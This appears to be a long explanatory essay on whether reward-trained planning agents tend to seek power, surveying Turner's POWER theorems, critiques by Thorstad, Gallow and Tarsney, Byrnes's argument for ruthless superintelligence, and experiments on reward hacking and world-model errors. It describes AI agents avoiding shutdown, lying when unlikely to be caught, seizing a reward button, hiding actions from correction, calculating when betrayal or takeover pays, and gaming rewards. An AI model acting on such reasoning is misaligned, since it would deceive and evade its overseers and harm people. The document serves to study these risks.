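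These figures depend on which rewards go into the average. If the only possible reward were 1 for being in Off, Off would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative. For example, a reward function with 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else has five versions. The one with the reward in Off favours Off, the three with it in Hub, A or B favour Hub, and the one with it in Start favours neither.

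The proof relies on a symmetry in the map. If a reward function makes Off the better choice, swapping the rewards of Off and Hub makes Hub the better choice, since the robot can stay at Hub and earn what it would have earned in Off. Each reward function that favours Off is therefore matched by one that favours Hub. In general, the region reachable through one action must contain a copy of the region reachable through the other, with the same pattern of visits but different states. The result then holds at every discount factor, given some conditions on which states the agent can reach.

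Turner and colleagues point out that their theorem also suggests that optimal policies tend not to break a vase straight away, because breaking it removes options. Yet the robot in the previous section broke the vase to save four steps. The theorem is about what holds across most reward functions, and many of these give an intact vase and a broken one different values, whereas the robot's reward counts parcels and gives them the same value. A result that holds for most reward functions may therefore not hold for the one a designer writes.

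### Where the discount factor matters

A simple change to the environment can remove an exact copy. Suppose the robot must pass through a corridor of ten places to reach Hub and can't stop in it. Suppose also that the reward is 1 everywhere except in one place, where it is 0. If that place is Off, Hub is the better choice. If it is Hub or anywhere in the corridor, Off is better because the robot would lose one step's reward on the way to a bay. Off is therefore better for eleven of these twelve reward functions, at any discount factor between 0 and 1.

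Turner and colleagues' results for $\gamma = 1$ need less symmetry. Here an optimal policy maximises the average reward over an endless run, so a loss in the corridor no longer matters and Hub wins by one vote to none. They prove that such policies tend to favour larger sets of long-run outcomes and not to end up in any single resting state. Since shutdown is often a resting state that the agent can't leave, they conclude that policies maximising average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for instance, getting caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of long-run outcomes available. The same result implies that a robot tends not to idle forever in any particular spot in a room, although it may still pass through that spot.

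Most learning agents use a $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with $\gamma$, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER than another at $\gamma = 1$ also does so when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. But they leave open how far the results about optimal behaviour carry over, and only conjecture that when $\gamma$ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

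An action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for more reward functions, either. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but with random rewards the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

For a short-horizon agent, the distance to its options matters a great deal. With $d$ places in the corridor and random rewards, the chance that Hub is the better choice becomes $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\gamma^{d+1}$:

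| Corridor | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.997 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| 10 places | 57.8% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| 333 places | 50.0% | 59.2% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 places | 50.0% | 50.0% | 65.2% |

A short horizon removes the bias towards distant options but hardly affects the bias towards options one step away. The calculation also gives every place in the corridor a random reward, and these nearer rewards outweigh the distant ones. A task reward may instead be zero throughout the corridor. If it is also zero at Off and positive in a bay, an exact planner prefers the corridor at any $\gamma$ above 0.

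In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner remarks that greedier optimal policies might tend to accumulate short-term power, and far-sighted ones long-term power. He proves that at $\gamma = 0$, with random rewards and predictable moves, the most powerful state within reach is the one that leads to the most states in one step. Suppose the robot can enter a lobby with four exits that all lead to the same closet, or a passage that leads to a hall with nine bays. On the POWER measure, the lobby scores $0.8 - 0.3\gamma$ and the passage $0.5 + 0.4\gamma$. The lobby is more powerful when $\gamma$ is below about 0.43, and the passage when it is above. A short-sighted agent could therefore also seek power, though only the short-term kind.

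At $\gamma = 1$, by contrast, the agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER, because the measure already includes everything it can reach. For example, if a robot can fetch a spare battery tomorrow, its POWER today already includes the options that battery would give it. The results for $\gamma = 1$ are therefore better evidence that an agent would avoid losing options than that it would keep acquiring resources.

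Discounting is also different from being unable to see far ahead. A planner might have $\gamma$ close to 1 but search only a few steps ahead. It could collect money or batteries as a rule of thumb, because it can't yet tell which opportunities it will need. Turner and colleagues' theorems don't cover this case, since they assume that the agent finds the best policy for its discount factor.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

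MuZero and Dreamer do not find optimal policies in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents can observe only part of the state in most real tasks. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but say that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

An agent can only keep open the options it knows about. Turner and colleagues give the example of an environment with five final states, two of which can be reached only by picking exactly the right action from an astronomically large number. With random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy final states, and would be 5/6 if it found all five. Until the agent discovers the rare actions, it does better by heading for the region with two easy final states than for the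 region with one easy and two hidden ones. With a better world model, it would prefer the other region.

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends the theory beyond optimal policies to *retargetable* decision-making procedures, which can be directed towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. A wide range of these procedures tend to seek power, and the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. Useful training processes are often retargetable, since developers want to use the same method for many tasks. This is a good reply to the objection about optimality, but the theory still counts parameter settings, which developers don't choose at random.

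In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar examine how training affects power-seeking. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals compatible with its training rewards, and argue that under some simplifying assumptions the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They therefore consider only the goals that training could have produced, rather than every possible reward function. They still need an assumption about how likely each of these goals is, and they assume that training produces an agent with a goal.

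### Which rewards to count

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He argues that what an agent would do with shuffled values is weak evidence of what it will do with its own. If a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it is not just luck that those values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more shuffled versions that favour crime, but it doesn't make that person much more likely to commit a crime.

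Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some shuffled versions may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They reply that it may still be hard to write a reward without bad power-seeking incentives. That is plausible, but it depends on how people write rewards and train agents, which the theorem doesn't model.

Thorstad's *Dreamland* example also tests the counting argument, by replacing the single Off state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. With 99 such states and three places in the region around Hub, Dreamland would be the better choice for about 97% of random reward functions as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This seems to be an easy way to make agents switch themselves off, if the theorem predicts behaviour. But if a sophisticated agent would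 treat all the sheep-counting as equivalent to shutdown, the number of available states does not reliably predict its choices.

The warehouse robot would not choose Dreamland, since counting sheep delivers no parcels. It would rather stay on because it earns reward by working and none when it is off, which is clear without counting reward functions. How much it would give up to stay on is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on its horizon. Thorstad accepts that a goal could be badly mis-specified if designers had to hard-code it as a simple instruction, but he doubts that a superintelligent agent would need to receive its goals this way. His doubt is less persuasive for a planner whose reward is a few lines of code.

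### Attainable value and power over people

Even an agent that seeks power in the sense of POWER may not seek power over anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power may be useful for many goals, that agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with a pure task reward has no such competing concerns, but it would still take control from people only if it gained more reward than it lost by doing so.

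An agent could also seek POWER for a benign goal, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. *Summary of the sequence* describes experiments that extend their definition of POWER to environments with multiple agents. In these experiments, agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the researchers actively tried to align those goals. The results support the concern about conflict, but they come from only a few reinforcement-learning environments.

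Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly represents ignorance of an agent's desires by drawing them at random. An agent facing a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. In more complex situations, Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

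Some philosophers question earlier steps in the argument. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

Tarsney offers a partial defence that doesn't involve discounting. He considers an agent that makes a finite series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. He defines its power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If the agent is destroyed, only one distribution remains, and it could presumably get the same one by surviving and doing nothing, so survival can only add to its options. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and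 more. If the extra options extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to reach it. For example, if a more powerful position would raise its chance of success from 90% to 95%, trying to reach it is worthwhile as long as the risk of total failure in the attempt is below about 5%.

This argument still holds when there is a deadline, as long as the agent has choices left to make before it. But we often can't use it to tell which of two positions is better, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither position includes everything the other offers. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent would give up very few possibilities by gaining the power to bring about almost any outcome.

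## Whether a task reward produces a ruthless agent by default

Concern for other people keeps Thorstad from robbing banks. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that an agent trained on a task reward would have no such concern. He expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this "by default", meaning unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. His claim is about future agents that learn from reward and plan with a world model, and he considers today's language models a different case.

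### Byrnes's argument

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. An AI that founds a company and runs it for years, or invents a new branch of science, can't be doing so by chance. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants.
3. A search of this kind looks for actions that maximise an objective by any means available.
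4. Nobody knows an objective that would be safe to maximise in this way.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence would have to rely on search.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The warehouse robot has five actions (roll, turn, lift, set down and wait), so if it chose among them at random, it would follow any particular 40-step route about once in $10^{28}$ attempts.

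The second premise is a judgement. When commenters asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two explanations, he conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He wrote that if there were another promising approach, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't rule out a third method.

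An ideal planner carries out whichever plan scores highest, so the third premise is true of it by definition. Real planners overlook some plans, and designers can limit the search, as they do with quantilizers. Byrnes also cites the experience of people who built these agents in the 2010s and saw them exploit loopholes in their rewards, which the next section covers. But "any means available" is too strong if the reward also scores the means. SafeDreamer avoided skidding because its designers had counted skids against it. The premise is therefore only worrying for means that nobody has scored, and the number of those depends on the fourth premise.

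### Ruthless and single-minded

Byrnes thinks an agent is ruthless, and dangerous, because it has no concern for people for their own sake, not because it wants only one thing. An agent that wants paper clips, staples and other office supplies is no safer than one that wants only paper clips, because neither cares about people. A ruthless agent can also make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences, or want something slightly different from what its reward code scores.

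If the warehouse robot also earned reward for tidy aisles and a charged battery, it would have three goals to balance, but a worker in its way would still matter only as an obstacle. Evidence that a trained agent has many goals is therefore a poor reply to Byrnes unless one of those goals is about people.

Ruthlessness isn't always harmful, either. Byrnes is happy for ruthless planners to play chess or design computer chips.

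### The search for a safe objective

Byrnes tests a proposed reward by putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it. A reward for each time the supervisor presses an "approve" button sounds friendly, but an agent that ruthlessly maximised button presses might kidnap the supervisor's children to make the supervisor keep pressing. Other proposals, such as rewarding "cooperation" or "flourishing", are so vague that nobody could turn them into code.

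Designers could also train a network on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its score as the reward. But strong optimisation tends to find strange inputs that the network scores highly by mistake. For example, if a program searches for the image that a classifier most confidently labels a banana, the result may look like random static. Designers could penalise actions unlike those in the training examples, much as Dreamer 4 penalises departures from human play. Byrnes expects designers to weaken any such penalty eventually, because they want the agents to produce original ideas.

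A clever agent might understand what its designers meant, but that understanding doesn't give it a reason to follow their intention, just as predicting broken glass doesn't give the robot a reason to avoid it. Even carefully designed rewards can be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* points out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it.

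A safe objective may still exist, and Byrnes thinks one probably does. His fourth premise is about what people currently know. He also guesses that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement-learning agents more powerful as into making them safe. If so, the lack of a known solution is only weak evidence that the problem is hard, but still a good reason not to build such an agent yet.

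### Whether agents want their reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues against the common assumption that training on a reward generally produces a "reward optimizer". He says reward changes an agent's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the warehouse robot were a reward optimizer and got hold of some loose barcode labels, it would wave them at the scanner instead of delivering parcels.

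The reason is easiest to see in policy-gradient learning, a family of model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. After each action, the network's weights $\theta$ change roughly by

$$\Delta\theta \propto A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $A(s,a)$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Reward affects the update only through $A$, after the robot has acted. If the robot has never waved a label, no update has directly strengthened waving. Its network also needn't contain any prediction of reward.

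In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. MuZero works differently, because its search compares predicted rewards before it acts. Suppose its model predicted that waving a label would earn +1 after five seconds. That plan would be worth $0.997^5 \approx 0.985$, compared with 0.887 for delivering a parcel through the glassware, so a MuZero-like robot would wave the label even if it had never tried this before.

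However, its model might not predict the +1. During training, the robot has seen parcels reach the dock and the scanner register them at the same moment. The model would predict reward for waving if it had learned to associate reward with the scanner's signal, but not if it had learned to associate reward with parcels on the dock. DreamerV3 is an intermediate case. Its actor learns from updates much like the one above, but on trajectories imagined by its world model. If that model predicted reward for waving, the actor could learn to wave before the robot had ever done so in the warehouse.

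Planners also rely on a learned value function, which can differ from the reward. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an earlier essay by Byrnes, gives the example of people who refuse a highly rewarding drug because their present values include not becoming addicted. He also expects an agent that earns reward when someone presses a big red button to want the button pressed, and to take control of it if possible. But the agent might not want to open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind the button. If it did so once, its value function would change and it would want to do it again.

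An agent that keeps learning soon corrects a mistaken estimate of this kind, because the reward updates its values once it acts. Byrnes therefore thinks such mistakes matter mainly when the agent does something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, or when it deliberately avoids trying something.

Turner's argument is therefore weaker for agents that plan, though they still may not want exactly what their reward scores. But this matters less to ruthlessness than it may seem, because a robot that wanted parcels on the dock, and would never fake a scan, would still drive through the glassware to get them there.

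### Honesty and not getting caught

A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that a learned value function could attach value to concepts such as obedience, prudence or keeping promises. A planner maximises its own evaluation of the states in its model, so its behaviour depends on which concepts that evaluation has learned. But the commenter warns that a long search may find plans that the model mistakenly scores as honest. An agent that works in the real world needs some protection against such errors just to be competent, and the commenter hopes the same protection might keep its honesty reliable.

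Byrnes objects that a supervisor can punish only the lies it detects during training, so the reward is ambiguous between "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying". Suppose a lie adds 0.2 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 1. If the supervisor catches 90% of lies, lying lowers the reward by 0.7 on average, and an agent that cares only about not getting caught will be as truthful as an honest one. If the supervisor catches only 10%, lying raises the reward by 0.1 on average. The honest agent still won't lie, so the reward favours the other agent.

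Another commenter replied that trying to break rules without getting caught may do worse than following them, if safe opportunities are rare and the punishment is severe. Suppose an agent has 100 chances to lie, and the supervisor is watching closely during 99 of them. An agent that lies whenever it thinks nobody is watching gains 0.1 from the one safe chance and loses 0.7 each time it misjudges one of the others. It does better than an honest agent only if it misjudges them less than about once in 700 times. Training might therefore favour honesty in an agent that is poor at telling when it is safe to lie. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to be very good at telling, since it could ask itself what the humans would be looking for.

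Developers might also look inside the network for signs of deception, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. Training the agent until the signs disappeared might teach it to hide its thoughts. If developers started again with the same training, he would expect the same result.

### Why most humans are not ruthless

Humans learn from reward and plan ahead, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes illustrates this with an elderly woman whose daughter is dying. A blizzard has cut off their house, and nobody will ever know what she does. She could comfort her daughter, wash the dishes, or torture her daughter out of curiosity. Byrnes predicts that over 90% of people in her position would offer comfort. This figure is an intuition rather than an experimental result, but few readers will expect it to be far off.

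Byrnes credits the innate drives that serve as the brain's reward function. In his theory, this reward depends partly on what a person is thinking about, while an ordinary task reward depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and its results. One part of the brain's reward makes other people's happiness feel good. That part alone could produce another ruthless maximiser, which might put everyone on a heroin drip. A second part makes people want approval, and he thinks it leads them to take pride in being honest and following norms, even in private.

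*Foom & Doom 2* calls preferences of this second kind "non-consequentialist", because they can concern what happens during an action as well as the outcome. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend may use all their intelligence to be one. Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have such preferences alongside goals for the future. He is not convinced that competition with other AIs, or the AI's own reflection, would necessarily remove these preferences. He is more worried about training, because the usual rewards depend only on outward behaviour.

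Some people plan and are still kind, so planning does not always make an agent ruthless. An ordinary task reward may still lack whatever makes people kind, which is much easier to believe of a reward that only counts parcels. It is less clear how easily engineers could copy what is missing. Byrnes accepts that people might need to grow up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed to become kind.

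One commenter thinks Byrnes overstates how hard it is to avoid a ruthless agent. The commenter argues that people evolved to be trustworthy because others could spot bad allies, and that developers could perhaps select AIs in the same way. Byrnes replies that evolution tried out a vast number of reward functions, whereas programmers normally write one and can't afford millions of large training runs to test alternatives. This is a good answer to anyone who expects kindness to appear on its own, but it is less convincing if developers deliberately test different rewards in smaller systems and the results carry over to larger ones.

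### When decency pays

Even a ruthless agent may behave well if betrayal costs it future business. Suppose cooperation earns an agent 1 at every step, while betrayal earns it $G$ once and nothing afterwards, because nobody will deal with it again. Betrayal pays only if

$$G > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 333 with $\gamma = 0.997$ and 10,000 with $\gamma = 0.9999$. Here a longer horizon makes the agent behave better.

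But now suppose that betrayal could let the agent take over the whole business and earn 2 at every step. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, it pays when

$$\frac{2p}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac12$$

The horizon no longer matters, and good behaviour now depends on whether other people can defeat the attempt. Byrnes expects that they won't be able to as AIs become more numerous and more capable. He also rejects the idea that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations will cooperate in the other 5%.

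A commenter suggested that coalitions of people and AIs might recognise ruthless agents and refuse to deal with them. Byrnes expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, which would leave no decent ones to join such a coalition. He also expects a clever ruthless agent to behave well as long as that is useful, though he agrees that AIs able to read each other's minds might change the outcome.

Training AIs to dislike risk might help. If the agent's utility were the square root of its income per step, the takeover would need a success probability above 71% instead of 50%. In a discussion of one such proposal, Byrnes objected that offering payment works only while people control the AI's resources. An AI that already had 99 other sources of income would have little reason to care about one more.

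### What Silver, Sutton and LeCun propose

Some leading reinforcement-learning researchers want to build agents that learn mainly from reward and planning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience. They propose rewards based on measurements of the world, with guidance from the user. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could direct a great deal of learning and correct mistakes early. If people became worried that an agent was making too many paper clips, for instance, the reward could be changed before the agent used up the Earth's resources.

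Byrnes objects that choosing between rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. For example, an agent rewarded for its user's fitness might force the user to exercise forever. If a reward combines 100 measurements, such as body mass index and company profits, and maximising any combination would be disastrous, then even a clever method for adjusting the weights won't prevent disaster.

Byrnes accepts that correcting agents by trial and error works well today. If the manager adds a penalty after finding broken glass, the warehouse robot can't do much about it. But an agent that could foresee the correction might treat it as another obstacle and hide what it was doing. So he disagrees with Silver and Sutton partly about how long people could keep correcting their agents. He says that goals covering only the next hour would reduce the danger, but would also give up the long-term planning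 that Silver and Sutton want.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun describes an agent that uses a world model to find actions with a low predicted cost, instead of maximizing a reward. Part of the cost is built in and learning can't change it, while a trained critic predicts future costs. He has since proposed "guardrail" objectives that every plan must satisfy in addition to its task. He argues that such a system can only act to meet the objectives its designers gave it, so users would find it hard to bypass the guardrails through conversation.

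SafeDreamer's cost limits are a small working example of a guardrail, but they cover only the hazards its designers named. Byrnes thinks LeCun's plan leaves the main problem unsolved because nobody knows how to write a built-in cost that would make a powerful planner care about people.

Byrnes lists Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, Sutton's Oak Lab and LeCun's AMI Labs among the groups trying to build general AI from reinforcement learning and search.

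### Systems that combine imitation and search

The fifth premise separates imitation from search, but many systems use both. A language model learns to predict human text and then produces the text it predicts, so it can pick up human habits without a reason to copy them. A planner that sees a man queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it has no reason to queue unless getting ice cream serves its goal. Byrnes therefore expects imitation to carry over ordinary human decency and planning to leave it out.

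After this first stage, developers train language models with reinforcement learning, for instance on problems whose answers a program can check. How much of the model's ability comes from each stage? *Foom & Doom 2* gives an invented example. A model's chance of writing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after imitation, 1% after training on feedback about its answers, and 30% after training on checkable problems. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for

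$$\frac{\log_2(10^{-3}/10^{-50})}{\log_2(0.3/10^{-50})} \approx \frac{156}{164} \approx 95\%$$

of the improvement. Byrnes's own estimate for language models is 99%. Yet the person using the model would mostly notice the rise from 0.1% to 30%.

Byrnes gives a similar example in the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Raising the accuracy of each step to 95% brings the success rate to 36%. The model can suddenly solve the problem, although it could already get each step right some of the time. *RL in Name Only?* also questions how much reinforcement learning is involved, arguing that its usual methods are hardly needed when the state is just the text written so far.

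But a small change to the model could matter a great deal for safety. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that facts about the world take up a lot of information, whereas goals and dispositions may take up very little. Reinforcement learning might therefore change what a model tries to do while leaving nearly all of its knowledge alone. Byrnes broadly agreed but insisted that imitation shapes goals too. He thinks training on checkable problems already makes language models somewhat more ruthless.

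To test whether imitation could lead to superintelligence, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a simulated world for thousands of years and asks whether they would invent new sciences, as humans have since 30,000 BC. He thinks today's kind of model never could. A model that invented new sciences would have to keep learning and decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only an objective could guide those decisions for long. The influence of the original human text would gradually fade. If each round of learning added as much data as the models started with, the human text would make up 1% of the total after 99 rounds.

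A more optimistic commenter proposes training the model's character throughout this process. If 10% of every new round went to character training, its share of the training data would approach 10% and stay there. That might be enough to keep the model decent, but the share of data doesn't measure influence on the model, so neither calculation settles the question.

New mathematical results from language models are also some evidence against the fifth premise. Byrnes replies that mathematicians can quickly understand these results using ideas they already have. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, which went far beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours, with no human games to imitate. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so AlphaZero is not a reliable guide to progress in other fields.

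Byrnes has named some results that would count against his view. If a company trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation, and it turned out not to be ruthless, he would "DEFINITELY feel confused". He would probably also be confused if a model reasoned in strings of characters that no human could read and still wasn't ruthless. But he does not promise to change his mind in either case, since he might find another explanation.

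## What existing agents have done

Byrnes expects ruthless agents partly because of experience with earlier agents. Researchers who trained agents on a task reward often found that the agents earned it in ways nobody wanted, a failure called *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. Victoria Krakovna keeps a long public list of examples, including one that Lehman and colleagues recounted in 2018. A graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that score well, to produce a program that could play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The resulting program won by default because it chose moves so far away on the board that its opponent crashed.

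OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent in a boat-racing game that collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

Neither case required foresight. The evolutionary algorithm kept the tic-tac-toe program because it won, and nothing in the process had to predict the crash. These examples are good evidence that a search for high scores finds loopholes its designers missed, but it is hard to judge from them how often this happens, because a list of failures leaves out the agents that did what their designers wanted. The damage was trivial, and a programmer who noticed the loophole could close it and run the training again.

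### Loopholes in a learned model

An agent that plans with a learned world model can also exploit the model's mistakes. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported in 2018 that policies trained inside a learned model could exploit its errors.

A simple calculation shows why this is likely. Suppose a planner compares several plans that are all really worth 0.5, and its model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically about 0.1. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, then on average:

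| Plans compared | Predicted value of the chosen plan | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A wider search finds a plan that looks better and isn't, because the planner is partly choosing the largest error.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested how well policies do when they learn from a world model alone. They trained DreamerV3 and four other agents to play Pong, a simple video game of table tennis. They then froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, with no further contact with the real game. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, and these are the averages over 20 real games:

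| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original agents played well, and every new policy lost heavily. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with all the agents except DIAMOND, and for each agent the new policies did worse in at least 22 games. They trained each original agent only once, so the exact figures could change with another run, but the pattern is consistent across agents.

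A low score in the real game doesn't show whether a policy learned a way to win that existed only in the model or learned nothing useful there. The imagined games suggest that policies had many chances to win in ways that wouldn't work in the real game. These games looked consistent when the original policies played, but when an independently trained player controlled the paddle, the ball disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced in impossible ways. A model can therefore look reliable while its own agent is playing and fail when another player behaves differently.

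Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents never needed a reliable simulator. Their models may only have supplied extra practice close to what the agents were already doing, while new experience of the real game corrected the errors. To test this, they froze the models at different points in training and let the policies continue learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM showed no steady trend. The explanation is therefore at most partial.

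The ball's size may be another part. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball that covers four pixels takes up about 0.1% of the picture, so a model can lose it and still reconstruct the picture almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues added a term to the training loss for the average error within the ball alone:

$$L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} e_i^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of pixels the ball covers, $|B|$ is the number of those pixels, and $e_i$ is the difference between the real and predicted values of pixel $i$. If the ball is out of view, the term is zero. In a separate comparison that used models trained on recorded games, adding this term raised the score of policies trained inside DreamerV3's model from −19.2 to −13.4. It helped with four of the five designs, though all of the policies still lost on average.

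These models failed to track the ball in Pong, which decides every point, until someone directed their focus to it. A crack in a vase might take up as few pixels, and the warehouse robot's reward would not train its model to detect it.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero's model doesn't have to reconstruct images. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how well it predicts rewards. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the reward the agent would really have earned with the reward its model predicted:

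$$\text{error} = \left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\;\right|$$

The errors were close to zero for the shortest sequences but grew with each additional step. This happened even when MuZero followed its usual behaviour, and within the five or ten steps that its training had covered. The errors were also larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training was very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits planning, because a deeper search won't find a good policy if the model predicts that the policy is bad.

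He and colleagues then stopped the policy network from guiding the search. They gave every action equal weight and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model. This search worked to some extent for the pole, though much less well than with a perfect simulator, and failed completely in the other two tasks. When the policy network guided the search again, planning did better than the policy network alone for the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout.

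The guidance therefore does more than save time. It keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Suppose the policy network gives an action a probability of 0.001, and the search starts untried actions at a score of 0. After 50 simulations from that state, the exploration term in MuZero's formula gives the action a bonus of

$$1.25 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.009$$

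A familiar action with an average score of 0.5 still scores far higher, so the search never tries the unfamiliar one. Even 800 simulations would raise the bonus only to about 0.04.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, found a similar loss of accuracy by adding a network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, another board game, the imagined positions blurred after 20 steps but broadly followed the real game. In three Atari games, the imagined screens stayed close to the real game only when the model restarted from a real screen every five steps, the furthest ahead it had learned to predict. Small moving objects, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, were especially likely to blur.

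Schrittwieser and colleagues had already suggested that longer searches helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go because its model might be less accurate in Atari. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning can correct many of the model's errors, but that very large searches can make MuZero play worse. One reason planning can correct errors may be that the search averages many estimates, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, although an error that always makes one kind of plan look good would not.

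All of these experiments used small, self-contained games and tasks. He and colleagues caution that their conclusions do not carry over directly to agents that train their models in other ways.

### Whether a bad model makes an agent safer

Inaccurate models should make ambitious schemes harder. If each imagined step has a 2% chance of containing an error that ruins the plan, a 15-step plan avoids such errors with probability $0.98^{15} \approx 74\%$, but a 200-step plan does so with probability $0.98^{200} \approx 2\%$. A plan to disable an off-switch or deceive a supervisor would probably be long and unlike anything the agent had done before, so the model would be least accurate where the agent most needed it. A search like MuZero's might also never consider such a plan.

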